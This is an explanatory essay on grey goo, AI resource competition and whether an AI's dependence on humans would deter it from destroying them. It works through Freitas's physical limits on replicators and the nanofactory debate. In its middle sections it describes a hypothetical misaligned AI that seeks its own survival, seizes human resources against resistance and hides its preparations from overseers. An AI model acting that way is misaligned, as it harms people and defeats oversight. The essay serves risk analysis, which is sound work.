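# Grey Goo, Resource Competition and Mutual Dependence: Would Advanced AI Have Reason to Destroy Humanity?

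## What do the grey-goo, resource-competition and mutual-dependence arguments claim?

Grey goo is a hypothetical catastrophe in which microscopic machines that copy themselves multiply out of control and consume all life on Earth. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described it in 1986 as a warning about a technology that did not yet exist. In the resource-competition scenario, an AI far more capable than people takes the land, energy and matter they live on because it has other uses for them. Neither scenario requires anyone to hate humanity. The mutual-dependence argument is an economic objection to the AI scenario. It holds that AI systems run on electricity, chips and repairs that humans supply, so an AI that destroyed humanity would harm itself.

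### Where grey goo came from

Drexler took his idea from a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman and developed it into what he later called molecular manufacturing, the use of programmable machinery to build products by placing molecules or atoms in exact positions. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined a general-purpose machine for doing this, the "assembler". An assembler that can build almost anything can presumably build another assembler, which would make it a replicator, a machine or organism that builds working copies of itself from surrounding materials.

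Drexler's book warns that artificial "plants" with leaves no better than the solar cells of the day could outgrow real plants and fill the world with inedible foliage. They would win by taking sunlight and ground, without attacking anything. Tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". These replicators need not be grey or gooey. Drexler chose the name "grey goo" to make the point that a replicator might outcompete every living thing and still be worth less than a species of crabgrass.

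In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had described a worst case because he feared the public would be won over by the benefits of nanotechnology and ignore its dangers. He had not expected swarms of "nanobugs" to become the popular picture of the whole field.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, did much to spread that picture with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for the magazine *Wired*. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology share a danger that earlier weapons lacked, because their products could copy themselves and "one bot can become many". Runaway copying on a computer network at worst brings down the network, but in these fields the copies would do damage in the physical world. He added that building them would take only knowledge, not rare materials or large plants,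 and that grey goo could begin with a simple laboratory accident. His remedy was "relinquishment", giving up research on self-replicating technologies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), arguing that the developments were inevitable and calling for ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), which the University of Toronto Magazine counts among the fiction that took up Drexler's idea, introduced swarms of tiny evolving robots to a much larger audience. Early in 2003 the Prince of Wales, now King Charles III, read a report on nanotechnology by the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation based in Canada, and began to arrange a meeting of experts. News of the plan got out, and according to Lean (2004), in *One will not be silenced*, the British newspapers all wrongly reported that grey goo was his main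 worry. The row prompted the government and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, to set up a committee on nanotechnology.

In July 2004 the prince wrote that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and that such beliefs belonged in science fiction. Times Higher Education's *Renewed calls for assessment of nanotechnology risks* (2004) reported his denial and the ETC Group's view that grey goo was a "red herring". A month earlier, Drexler had called the scenario an obsolete distraction, though he maintained that no physical law forbids it. So by that summer, the people whom the public most associated with the alarm had all disowned it. This is good evidence about the press coverage but weak evidence about whether anyone could build a dangerous replicator.

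### The grey-goo argument in steps

Stripped of its imagery, the argument has four premises:

- G1. A machine can build working copies of itself from materials and energy that it finds in the open environment.
- G2. Someone builds such a machine, and it gets loose, by accident or on purpose.
- G3. Living matter can supply most of what the machine needs in order to go on copying.
- G4. The machines multiply and spread faster than natural limits, living competitors or human countermeasures can check them.

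If all four hold, the replicators turn the biosphere into more replicators and waste, and people die along with everything they eat.

G1 asks for more than it seems to. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes a list drawn up by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an organisation that studied the technology's risks, of five abilities that grey goo would have to combine in one small package. It must move through the environment. It needs a shell against chemicals and ultraviolet light, and a full set of blueprints with a computer to read them. It has to break down whatever it meets into simple feedstock, and then it has to build with the feedstock. A tabletop factory with nanoscale parts would have only the last of these, and its tiny fabricators would stop working once someone removed them from the machine. Whether G3 and G4 can hold is a matter of heat, energy and chemistry,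 which Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, was the first to work through in numbers. ("Ecophagy", the eating of an ecosystem, is his more exact name for grey goo.)

### An accident, a weapon and an expanding AI

G2 includes both possibilities, "by accident or on purpose", and the difference matters a great deal. In *Existential Risks*, an early survey of threats to human survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) ranked sudden ways for humanity to end by his rough sense of their likelihood. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, and accidental grey goo only sixth.

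In the accident scenario, mindless replicators escape from people who never meant to release them. Bostrom considered this a lesser worry because engineers can prevent it in many ways. They can avoid self-replication, make the machines depend on a rare chemical that does not occur in the wild, seal them in, or design them so that almost any copying error is fatal. Freitas likewise judged that a replicator able to eat every sort of living matter would take long, deliberate work to build and was highly unlikely to arise by accident alone. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology went further and saw no risk of an accident at any point, which seems too strong. Bostrom compares the situation to nuclear technology, where purely peaceful and safe use is technically possible but military rivalry produced large arsenals on hair-trigger alert. An arms race in replicators could likewise make accidents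 likely, even though careful civilian engineers would never allow them.

In the weapon case, somebody builds replicators as a tool. The Center saw essentially no military or commercial value in grey goo and only limited value for terrorists, but thought that someone could use it for blackmail, or that hobbyists might release it much as they release computer viruses. Joy pointed out that a designer could make such devices destroy only a certain region or group, which would remove the weapon's most obvious drawback, that it would also destroy whoever used it.

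Unlike grey goo, the expanding AI is an intelligent system that pursues a goal and acquires whatever helps achieve it, by any means available. It might use replicators, but it might also use ordinary factories, robots, fraud or purchase orders. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

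The three cases differ most in whether deterrence can work. To deter someone is to make one of their options worse so that they choose another, which requires something that can compare outcomes and act on the comparison. A runaway replicator executes a fixed program. It has no trade to lose, and it would consume even the last engineer who could repair it. An argument from mutual dependence therefore doesn't apply to the accident once the machines are loose. At most, it gives whoever runs the laboratory, human or AI, a reason to prevent their release. In the weapon case, the argument applies only to the owner. A blackmailer presumably hopes to live and spend the money, but the suicidal regimes and terrorists Bostrom had in mind do not. The expanding AI is the only case in which the argument applies to the thing that does the destroying.

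### Why an indifferent AI might take what people need

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users do not want. A system has a goal in this sense if it reliably picks actions that bring about some outcome, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness. Misalignment can come from an ordinary mistake, such as when designers set as the final goal something they meant only as a step toward it.

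An instrumental goal is one pursued because it helps to achieve other goals. People want money for this reason, often before they know what they will spend it on. *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, a post on the forum LessWrong that is sceptical of the whole danger, explains the idea fairly. A system that aims to learn cannot learn once it is switched off, so staying on becomes a subgoal even though nobody programmed it in. Specialists call the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same subgoals "instrumental convergence". Besides survival, the obvious examples of such subgoals are getting energy, raw materials and computing power.

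From here it is a short way to resource competition, the conflict that arises when two parties want the same energy, matter, land or computing power, whether or not either bears the other ill will. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us* takes up the natural question of why an AI with no interest in humans would bother to harm them. Its answer begins from the energy stored in living things, which is the reason animals eat plants and each other. It quotes a line by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". In steps:

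- R1. An advanced AI pursues a long-term goal that gives human survival little or no weight.
- R2. More energy, matter, land and computing power would advance that goal, almost whatever it is.
- R3. People occupy, consume or consist of some of those resources.
- R4. The AI becomes able to take them in spite of human resistance.
- R5. Taking them serves the goal better than leaving them alone or paying for them.

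In R4, humanity dies as a side effect of AI taking resources by force. A milder route to the same end, in which nobody breaks a law, has been in print since the 1990s. Joy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to compete among themselves for matter, energy and space until prices rose beyond human reach. Moravec thought this required a completely free market, and that governments could tax the robots' output and keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long while.

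R5 usually goes unspoken, because to many writers it looks obvious. It is the premise that the economic reply denies.

### Mutual dependence, and two strengths of it

Two parties are mutually dependent when each would be worse off, or unable to carry on, without the other. Joy's essay reproduces a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, that Joy found in a book by Kurzweil. The passage predicts that people will hand over decisions to machines until switching them off "would amount to suicide". *The AI Apocalypse Myth* argues instead that an AI that exterminated humans would be committing suicide, whereas humans could live perfectly well without AI. The post calls the relation symbiotic, but it describes dependence on one side only. The direction of dependence matters because an AI's need for people restrains the AI, while people's need for AI makes them slower to switch it off.

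The dependence argument claims that an AI has reason not to destroy humans if it gains from trade with them or needs their labour. It therefore concerns the AI's dependence on humans. The argument has a weaker and a stronger version, and its defenders do not always say which they mean.

The stronger version is that an AI could not operate at all without human work. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made this case in reply to Yudkowsky's picture of everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. Data centres depend on a grid that people run and repair. Their specialised processors last roughly five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains, with a few key firms at each step and much of the know-how in the heads of individual engineers. An AI could not be sure of managing all this itself without practice, and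 people would notice it practising semiconductor manufacture far more easily than they would notice it lying. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* gives the popular version of the argument: people already toil to build the server farms, chip plants and power supplies, so why would a superintelligence get rid of them?

In the weaker version of the mutual-dependence argument, the AI could manage alone but does better with people around, because they sell it things that would cost it more to make itself. The theory of comparative advantage explains how this can be true even if people are worse than the AI at making everything. If the AI killed them, it would lose only the profit from trade, so it could rationally do so if their land and energy were worth more.

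Both versions fit one set of premises:

- D1. The AI has a long-term goal and must keep operating in order to reach it.
- D2. Human activity helps it, either (a) by making trade profitable or (b) by doing work without which it would stop.
- D3. If it destroyed humanity it would lose that help and could not replace it as cheaply, or in time.
- D4. The loss would outweigh everything it gained from human resources and from being rid of human interference.
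- D5. The AI foresees this and acts accordingly.

D1 overlaps with R1, which makes the dependence argument harder to dismiss than it first appears. AI Impacts grants that an AI need not care whether it survives, but replies that an AI without long-term goals would also have much less reason to gather resources. Dropping the assumption of long-term goals therefore weakens both the dependence argument and the resource-competition argument. An AI might still destroy humanity and itself in something like a murder-suicide, which does occur among humans.

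D3 is more open to objection. In replies to *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, several commenters accept that killing everyone would be suicidal for AI today but deny that this will last. One notes that Uber could not earn money without human drivers and tried to develop driverless cars anyway. The post's author concedes in the same discussion that AIs will eventually stop needing people, and hopes instead that empathy grows with intelligence, which is a different argument. Another commenter points out that humans depend on animals, most of which are now livestock. Even if AI did depend on people, that would protect them only in the numbers and condition in which they were useful.

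| Argument | Technology | Motive | Power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey goo | A replicator that can live off the open environment (G1, G3) | None in the machines; carelessness or malice in whoever releases them (G2) | Growth that overwhelms rivals and defences (G4) | Spread outpaces the human response (G4) |
| Resource competition | An AI that can plan and act in the physical world | A long-term goal with little weight on people (R1, R2); taking beats paying (R5) | Enough to overcome human resistance (R4) | Long enough for the AI to gain that power |
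| Dependence through trade | Humans still make something worth buying (D2a) | A long-term goal (D1); trade pays better than seizure (D4) | Seizure stays costly, or yields little | As long as trade pays better |
| Dependence through labour | Machines cannot yet maintain and expand their own physical base (D2b) | A long-term goal that requires continued operation (D1) | Humans still run the grid, the mines and the chip plants | Until self-sufficiency, when machines can do without human labour |

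## Could self-replicating machines consume the biosphere?

Physics does not rule out self-replicating machines consuming the biosphere. According to figures Freitas assembled in 2000, replicators could in theory turn the living world into copies of themselves within hours, but their waste heat would probably stretch the process to weeks or months. His paper tests premises G3 (living matter can feed the machines) and G4 (nothing stops them in time). He began with a single replicator in ideal conditions, then added limits one at a time.

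Living matter is the obvious food for self-replicating machines because it supplies both carbon and energy. Freitas assumed the machines would be made mostly of diamond-like carbon, and carbon makes up about 23% of living things by weight but only 0.03% of the Earth's crust. Rock also could not power them, because its natural radioactivity gives off hundreds of billions of times less power per cubic metre than a working nanomachine would need.

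### Growth without limits

Freitas's replicator is a minimal machine with two molecular arms and a simple computer. It has about 70 million atoms and a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. Using Drexler's theoretical design for an arm that could pick up and place about a million molecules a second, Freitas estimated that the replicator would need at least perhaps 100 seconds to copy itself. Arms that moved a hundred times faster might reduce this to one second, but he thought that was probably unachievable because they would run too hot and make too many errors.

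If every part of a new machine starts work as soon as it is ready, the total mass grows as

M(t) = M₀ e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass, t the time elapsed and τ the copying time. Freitas took the mass of all living things as 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, which contains enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of replicators. That is 7 × 10³² times the mass of the first machine. The natural logarithm of this ratio is about 76, so the conversion takes 76 copying times, or 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. If each machine has to be complete before it can start copying, the population doubles every 100 seconds instead. It then needs about 109 doublings, which take three hours.

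The size of the first release has little effect on the total time. Starting with a billion replicators instead of one saves only 35 minutes. Copying time matters much more. Drexler calculated that a general-purpose molecular manufacturing system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds, and at that rate the process would take 21 hours instead of two.

### Distance, sulphur and fuel

Replicators cannot eat what they have not reached. Machines this small would mostly drift on the wind, at roughly 10 metres per second. If N evenly spaced sites release them at once, the shortest time to cover the globe is roughly

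t = √(4πR² / N) / v

where R is the Earth's radius and v the speed of travel. One site needs about 30 days. Ten thousand sites need six hours, and a million need 40 minutes. So distance is a serious obstacle for an accident, which starts in one place, but not for an attacker with enough aircraft.

A single colony would also stop growing exponentially. The land carries about 10 kg of living matter per square metre, so a colony that copied itself every 100 seconds would outgrow its supply of biomass in under two hours, after stripping a circle about 65 km in radius. After that, only the machines at the edge would have biomass to consume. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, show that a population that can grow only at its boundary grows with the square of time.

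Scarce elements would also slow replication. The nanomachine designs that Freitas examined contain 4% to 8% sulphur, whereas living matter contains about 0.2%. He estimated that waiting for sulphur could make each copy take 19 to 41 times as long, which would lengthen a two-hour copying time to at most three or four days. He treated the shortage as a delay, but it would also limit how many replicators could be made from living matter. The sulphur in all living things would be enough for only a tenth to a quarter as many replicators as their carbon would, and the machines would have to extract the rest from soil and rock. However, a different design might need much less sulphur, and one of the components he examined was already 91% carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen.

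Replicators that burned biomass would have plenty of fuel at first. The living matter on a square metre of land holds about ten times as much energy as a full day of clear sunshine delivers, and burning all living matter would use only 0.5% of the oxygen in the air. But all biomass together holds about 10²³ joules, slightly less than it would take to build 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of replicators at 100 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram. The machines also could not build with the carbon they burned. Freitas therefore doubted that they could turn every carbon atom into machinery on chemical energy alone, but the biosphere would lose the carbon whether the machines burned it or built with it.

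### The heat limit

Building replicators releases heat, and over time the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. When the planet's temperature is steady, the heat coming in equals the heat going out:

P(replicators) + P(sun) = 4πR²εσT⁴

Here P is power, T is the surface temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant, and ε measures how well the surface radiates. Freitas set ε at 0.97, close to the maximum, a choice that favours the replicators. The right-hand side then comes to 2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ watts, and sunlight contributes 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts.

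Without replicators, this simplified Earth settles at 281 kelvins, or 8°C. If it warms by 4°C, it radiates an extra 10¹⁶ watts, so the replicators can give off only that much heat without warming it further. This is about 6% of incoming sunlight and roughly a thousand times the power humanity generated when Freitas wrote. He chose 4°C because he thought climate scientists would immediately notice roughly that much warming.

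The calculation also depends on how much energy is wasted in building each kilogram of new machinery. Freitas used 100 MJ, Drexler's estimate for chemical processing in which saving energy is not a main aim. Multiplied by 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of biomass, this gives 5 × 10²³ joules for the last doubling of the population. At 10¹⁶ watts, the Earth would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months, to shed that much heat.

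The limit takes effect early because a fast-copying population gives off a great deal of heat for its size. A population of mass M that wastes E joules per kilogram and copies itself every τ seconds produces ME/τ watts. If the Earth may warm to an average of 27°C, the replicators can give off about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts. At 100 seconds per copy and 100 MJ per kilogram, they would reach this ceiling in under two hours, at a mass of 5 × 10¹⁰ kg, or 0.001% of all biomass.

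After that, the ability to copy faster does not speed up growth, because the population can add only a fixed mass per second. Each doubling therefore takes twice as long as the one before. In this example, about 17 heat-limited doublings remain. They take seven months in total, and the last one takes about half of that time.

The time for the last doubling is proportional to the energy wasted, so efficient machines would change the result completely:

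| Heat released per kg built | Earth warms by 4°C | Average reaches 27°C | Average reaches 100°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | 20 months | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10 MJ | 2 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 0.1 MJ | 14 hours | 3 hours | 17 minutes |

Drexler thought 0.1 MJ was possible in theory if machines could assemble molecules in small, almost reversible steps. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this, and he expected a machine able to digest every kind of living matter to be among the less efficient ones. The last column shows roughly the highest temperature the process could reach, because water boils at 100°C at normal pressure and the replicators would lose the chemistry that depends on liquid water.

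Global averages also understate the heating near the replicators. All the energy in the world's biomass would warm the oceans by about 0.01°C if they absorbed it evenly, but it would heat the replicators and the plants they were eating by about 5,000°C if it stayed in them. Because air conducts heat poorly and a thin layer of it lies almost still over leaves and grass, a fast outbreak would probably char the plants it was consuming.

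### Correcting the 20 months

The figure of 20 months covers only the last doubling. By Freitas's own rule, the whole heat-limited phase takes about twice as long, or 40 months. But he also overestimated the heat. He counted 100 MJ for every kilogram of biomass, though replicators could make up at most 23% of that mass, and his total of 5 × 10²³ joules is five times the energy that the biomass contains. If it is the machines' only fuel, they can release no more than about 10²³ joules from start to finish. An Earth 4°C warmer could shed that in about four months. (Sunlight would let them build more, but most of it would have ended up as heat anyway.)

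Freitas's estimate of biomass, 1,100 billion tonnes of carbon, is also too high. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combined hundreds of studies and estimated about 550 billion tonnes, with an uncertainty of a factor of 1.7 either way. In the unlimited case, halving the biomass removes one doubling of the replicators and shortens the time by about 70 seconds. In the heat-limited case it halves the time, from 20 months to 10 by his accounting.

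The newer census also implies less fuel. Bar-On and colleagues put dry biomass at about twice its carbon, or 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg in all. If it burns like wood, it would release about 2 × 10²² joules, which the warmer Earth could shed in under four weeks. The replicators would still have used only part of the carbon, but they would have destroyed the biosphere, except perhaps for about 15% of its biomass, mostly microbes deep underground.

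The heat limit is real, but 20 months is not a dependable minimum. A consistent calculation using 100 MJ per kilogram and 4°C of warming gives a few weeks to a few months. That result depends on the 100 MJ figure, which nobody has measured because nobody has built such a machine.

### Replicators in the air and on the seabed

Freitas also considered replicators that grow on something other than living matter and kill the biosphere indirectly. One kind, "grey dust", would float in the air, take carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. It would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, because the air contains almost nothing else to build with. Each machine would also need a graphite shell to block ultraviolet light, which would make it larger and slower to copy. Freitas estimated that the smallest workable machine would have a radius of 275 nanometres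 and take about 46 minutes to copy itself.

Starting from one machine, grey dust would dim the Sun by 1% after 1.85 days and block it completely about three and a half hours later. That calculation ignores travel time, so a single release would need closer to a month to darken the whole planet. Once the sky was dark, the machines would shade one another and growth would stop being exponential. As a defence, Freitas proposed that tiny solar-powered robots drag a net with holes smaller than the dust through the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. A million launch sites would each send up 88 kg of these robots.

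The warning would be only three and a half hours because the replicators grow exponentially, and better sensors would add little to it. At full darkness, the air would hold about 2 × 10²⁷ replicators, over a thousand times the 1.7 × 10²⁴ bacterial cells that *Biodiversity restated* (2025) reports for the lower atmosphere. If monitors detected the replicators when they were only as common as airborne bacteria, the warning would be five and a half hours. Each further hundredfold gain in sensitivity would add another three and a half hours, so the nets would have to be ready before an outbreak began.

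"Grey plankton" would grow on the seabed and later move onto land. Frozen methane on the seabed holds at least ten times as much carbon as Freitas estimates is in the biosphere, but combining methane with dissolved carbon dioxide yields only about 0.5 MJ per kilogram of carbon. The machines would therefore have to use about 200 kg of carbon to build one kilogram of themselves, or else bring oxygen down from the surface.

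Freitas calculated that 20,000 tonnes of grey plankton would warm the bottom water enough for existing instruments to notice. This looks too optimistic, because he assumed that heat spreads slowly through still water, so that 0.005 watts per square metre would be enough. By his own figures, the Earth's interior gives off ten times as much, yet it does not heat the bottom water by anything like 10°C, because seawater moves and mixes.

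### Would detection be enough?

Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect all of these outbreaks early enough for an effective defence. He recommended constant infrared surveillance from satellites, sampling of land, sea and air, research on countermeasures, and an immediate international moratorium on machines that forage and copy themselves. Replicators that grew slowly to avoid detection would also have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of all biomass each year just to outpace plant regrowth.

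His conclusion depends on constant monitoring and on defenders having nanotechnology at least as good as the attackers'. Under those conditions, he thought defenders would have three advantages: they can stockpile machines in advance, their machines do not have to copy themselves, and disabling a complex device usually takes less energy than building one.

The programmer and cryptographer Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, praised Freitas's calculations but rejected their reassuring conclusion. He called the 20-month scenario absurd because it has replicators limiting their heat to avoid notice while they eat the entire biosphere. People would notice the loss of New York even if temperatures didn't rise. He also objected to the 100 MJ figure, which Drexler had meant for systems in which efficiency hardly mattered, whereas the designer of a stealthy replicator would make efficiency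 a priority. At 10 MJ, the seven months in Freitas's 27°C example shrink to about three weeks.

In support, Finney cited Freitas's figure of 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon for plants and complained that the paper made nanotechnology less capable than biology. But burning glucose releases about 40 MJ per kilogram of the carbon in it, so most of the 38 MJ is energy that plants store rather than waste. Finney may still be right that replicators could need only 10 MJ, but the plant figure is not evidence for that.

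Finney's best point is that defences might come too late. To protect all plants, animals and fungi, Freitas imagined 10²¹ microscopic robots that would visit every one of their cells about once a year and spend 100 seconds on each. Finney replied that this would be among the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, and that grey goo could have destroyed the world ten times over before anyone deployed it. In a second message, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), he questioned whether grey dust was chemically possible, but also doubted that the atmospheric net would work. Defenders would also have to clear the dust from every animal's lungs, and one missed machine could restart the outbreak. Freitas's case holds only if defensive technology arrives first, which his physics doesn't guarantee.

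The heat limit also protects people less than it protects the biosphere. Replicators built as a weapon could multiply quietly, stop copying, and then attack. Freitas estimated that such machines could kill a person in one second if they made up 0.06% of the person's body mass. For eight billion people, that is about 3 × 10⁸ kg, a thirtieth of the mass at which fast-copying replicators would warm the Earth by 4°C. The swarm would not need to consume the biosphere first, but it would still have to reach everyone.

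Joy had a different objection to Drexler's proposed defence, an active shield that would act as a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Joy's *Wired* essay argued that nothing could stop the shield from developing "autoimmune problems" and attacking the biosphere itself. According to Freitas and Merkle, Joy responded to Freitas's paper late in 2000 by calling such a shield "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

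Freitas's numbers give this worry some support. He imagined about 10¹¹ monitoring robots circulating in each human body. His formula for hostile machines implies that the same number of robots of the same size, equipped with drills and fuel, could kill their host in about 40 minutes.

Part of the answer is that Freitas wanted defenders that cannot copy themselves, so a fault in one could not multiply. Freitas and Merkle add that attempts to block the research would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups working on defences. They quote Joy conceding in 2003 that "the good guys" need a head start. This is a reasonable argument for studying defences, but it does not show that a worldwide shield would be safe to switch on.

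### What bacteria show

Bacteria show that something as small as Freitas's machine can gather material from its surroundings and copy itself. *The sizes of life* (2023) gives a typical mass of about 10⁻¹⁵ grams for bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled microbes, and Freitas's machine weighs about the same.

The fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes. At 20 minutes per doubling, a single cell's descendants would outweigh the biosphere, by Freitas's estimate of its mass, in about 37 hours, but this has never happened in billions of years. According to Freitas and Merkle, uninterrupted exponential growth requires abundant materials and energy, somewhere for waste to go, room to spread, and freedom from predators and other causes of early death. Outside a laboratory, bacteria rarely have all of these for long, so their numbers level off or rise and fall with those of their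 predators. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that bacteria make up about 15% of biomass, and that 90% of that bacterial mass lies deep underground, where cells take months to thousands of years to replace themselves. Spreading is also difficult. Freitas notes that when engineers injected pollution-eating bacteria into the ground, the cells stuck to iron oxides in the soil and hardly moved through the water.

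Bacteria are weaker evidence about what a designer could build. Other organisms have evolved to eat, infect and poison bacteria, but would probably have no way to digest a diamond-like machine. Evolution also works by small changes to what already exists, so it may never have produced the designs an engineer would choose. The limits on heat and energy, however, apply to any replicator, living or not.

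The most important evidence may be that no bacterium eats everything. Each kind digests a limited range of materials and needs a suitable temperature and acidity. Since bacteria have evolved for so long and in such numbers, their limits suggest that the ability to eat everything has significant drawbacks, though they do not prove that it is impossible. A replication time of 100 seconds also looks too short, since Freitas's 70 million atoms are the minimum for two arms and a computer, and a machine that could digest every kind of living matter would surely need more.

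A machine that consumes only one material would be much easier to make. For the near term, Freitas worried most about simple replicators that consume a uniform, energy-rich material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt, because traffic would carry them around the world. He estimated that the world's roads contain about 3 × 10¹³ kg of asphalt, or 0.6% of his estimate for biomass. Losing it would be a disaster for transport, but people could survive it.

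## Would advanced AI make runaway replicators more likely?

Advanced AI would probably make it easier to build dangerous replicators on purpose, but it adds little to the risk that some will escape by accident. Molecular manufacturing, if it ever works, is likely to use fixed factories that could not survive outdoors. An AI could still help someone design a replicator that can survive outdoors, or build one for its own purposes. How soon an AI could do either depends mainly on laboratory chemistry, where progress has been slow.

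### Factories instead of swarms

Drexler's 1986 assembler was a robot the size of a bacterium. One such robot could never make anything large enough to use, so it would first have to build an enormous number of copies of itself. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003), Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, instead described a programmable factory in which many tiny fabricators work side by side. They make small blocks, and other machines join the blocks into larger and larger parts.

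Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (June 2004) that a factory's machinery does not need to be able to move about, use natural resources or mutate. A free-living replicator of the grey goo kind needs at least the first two abilities. The paper's abstract appears in *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a press release from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded.

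The factory's output depends on the number and speed of its arms, which work just as well when fixed in place. It needs purified raw materials, so it could not run on material from a forest.

Bacteria mutate because each one carries its own instructions, and when it copies them wrongly, its descendants inherit the error. A factory arm controlled by a central computer has no descendants, so if it breaks, it makes bad parts until someone replaces it. The factory's software could also compare every copy of the instructions with the original and block any that differed.

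Phoenix still concluded that his factory should be able to duplicate itself. The number of factories could then keep doubling for as long as someone supplied power and materials, which is why the 2004 title contains the word "exponential". The argument defeats premise G1, that the machine copies itself from what it finds in the open environment, but it does not rule out rapid growth under human control.

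Engineers who did want small replicators could still restrain them. They could use the rare-chemical safeguard that Bostrom mentioned, or the "broadcast architecture" that Freitas and Merkle recommend, in which the machines receive their instructions from outside and stop when the signal stops.

This argument is convincing about accidents. A runaway replicator would take much more work to build than a useful manufacturing system and would be worse at manufacturing, so nobody is likely to make one by mistake. Drexler wrote that researchers had begun to discard small self-replicating designs more than a decade before 2004, and he regretted not having described desktop factories sooner.

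This argument gives much less reassurance about deliberate use. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone could build a dangerous replicator "with great difficulty and little incentive", and they wanted this prohibited. But someone who wants to cause a catastrophe already has the incentive, and a nanofactory would reduce the difficulty because it could make the parts. They worried more about weapons that do not replicate, which a nanofactory could make in huge quantities. An arms race in such weapons could begin even if nobody built a replicator.

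### Was the machinery possible?

Many scientists thought the discussion premature. In 2003, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering held a workshop for the study that followed the Prince of Wales's intervention. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many of those present thought self-replicating "nanorobots" were likely to be physically impossible. The study's final report, in July 2004, said more cautiously that it had found no evidence that anyone would develop such machines in the foreseeable future. It gave more attention to the possible toxicity of nanoparticles, which companies were already making. A month later, Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) called visions of grey goo "probably wide of the mark".

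The best-known dispute about feasibility was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between them in the magazine Chemical & Engineering News. Smalley had argued in 2001 that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control the atoms in a reaction. He argued that these fingers, being made of atoms too, would be too fat to fit into the space, and that the atoms they held would stick to them.

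Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position, and the atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours as they do in any reaction. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that build proteins) carry out reactions without fingers.

Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said the ones we know need water, and nothing that works in water can build a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He argued that Drexler's device would either be a water-based life form, with all the weaknesses of one, or work dry and need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

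Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning arms could bring molecules together, as liquid and random motion do in a test tube. He argued that holding the molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions, and that the intended reactions could be as reliable as switching in a computer. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and he expected very few reactions to work reliably.

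Drexler won the argument about fingers, because Smalley had attacked a design that Drexler had not proposed. Drexler's position is weaker on which reactions work, because only experiments can settle that and he had none to cite. An assembler would also need close to the reliability that Drexler claimed, although a design can tolerate some faults. If a machine laid down the 70 million atoms of Freitas's minimal replicator in pairs and got 99.9% of the placements right, it would make about 35,000 mistakes in every copy.

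Smalley's objection also leaves a gap, because it counts against dry machines that can build almost anything. A dangerous replicator only has to build copies of itself, not radios or lasers, and water-based life already copies itself.

### What happened in the laboratory

Freitas, Merkle and a few colleagues tried to answer doubts like Smalley's through research. Their Nanofactory Collaboration began in the early 2000s and planned to build diamond-like structures by moving molecules into place mechanically. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) traced the project's later history in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*.

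One of the group's theoretical papers examined a tool that would pick up a pair of carbon atoms and leave it on a diamond surface. The tool has to form a chemical bond with the pair and later break it, because at this scale it can't simply grip and let go. In the calculations, the pair attached to the surface easily, releasing about 3 electronvolts (eV), roughly the energy of one strong chemical bond. Pulling the tool away and leaving the pair behind then took about 5 eV, more than tearing the pair off again. In later simulations, a tool tipped with germanium failed four times out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. The tools could also fuse with each other or pick up stray hydrogen. In a later paper, the group claimed that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a better simulation, which titotal found hard to believe.

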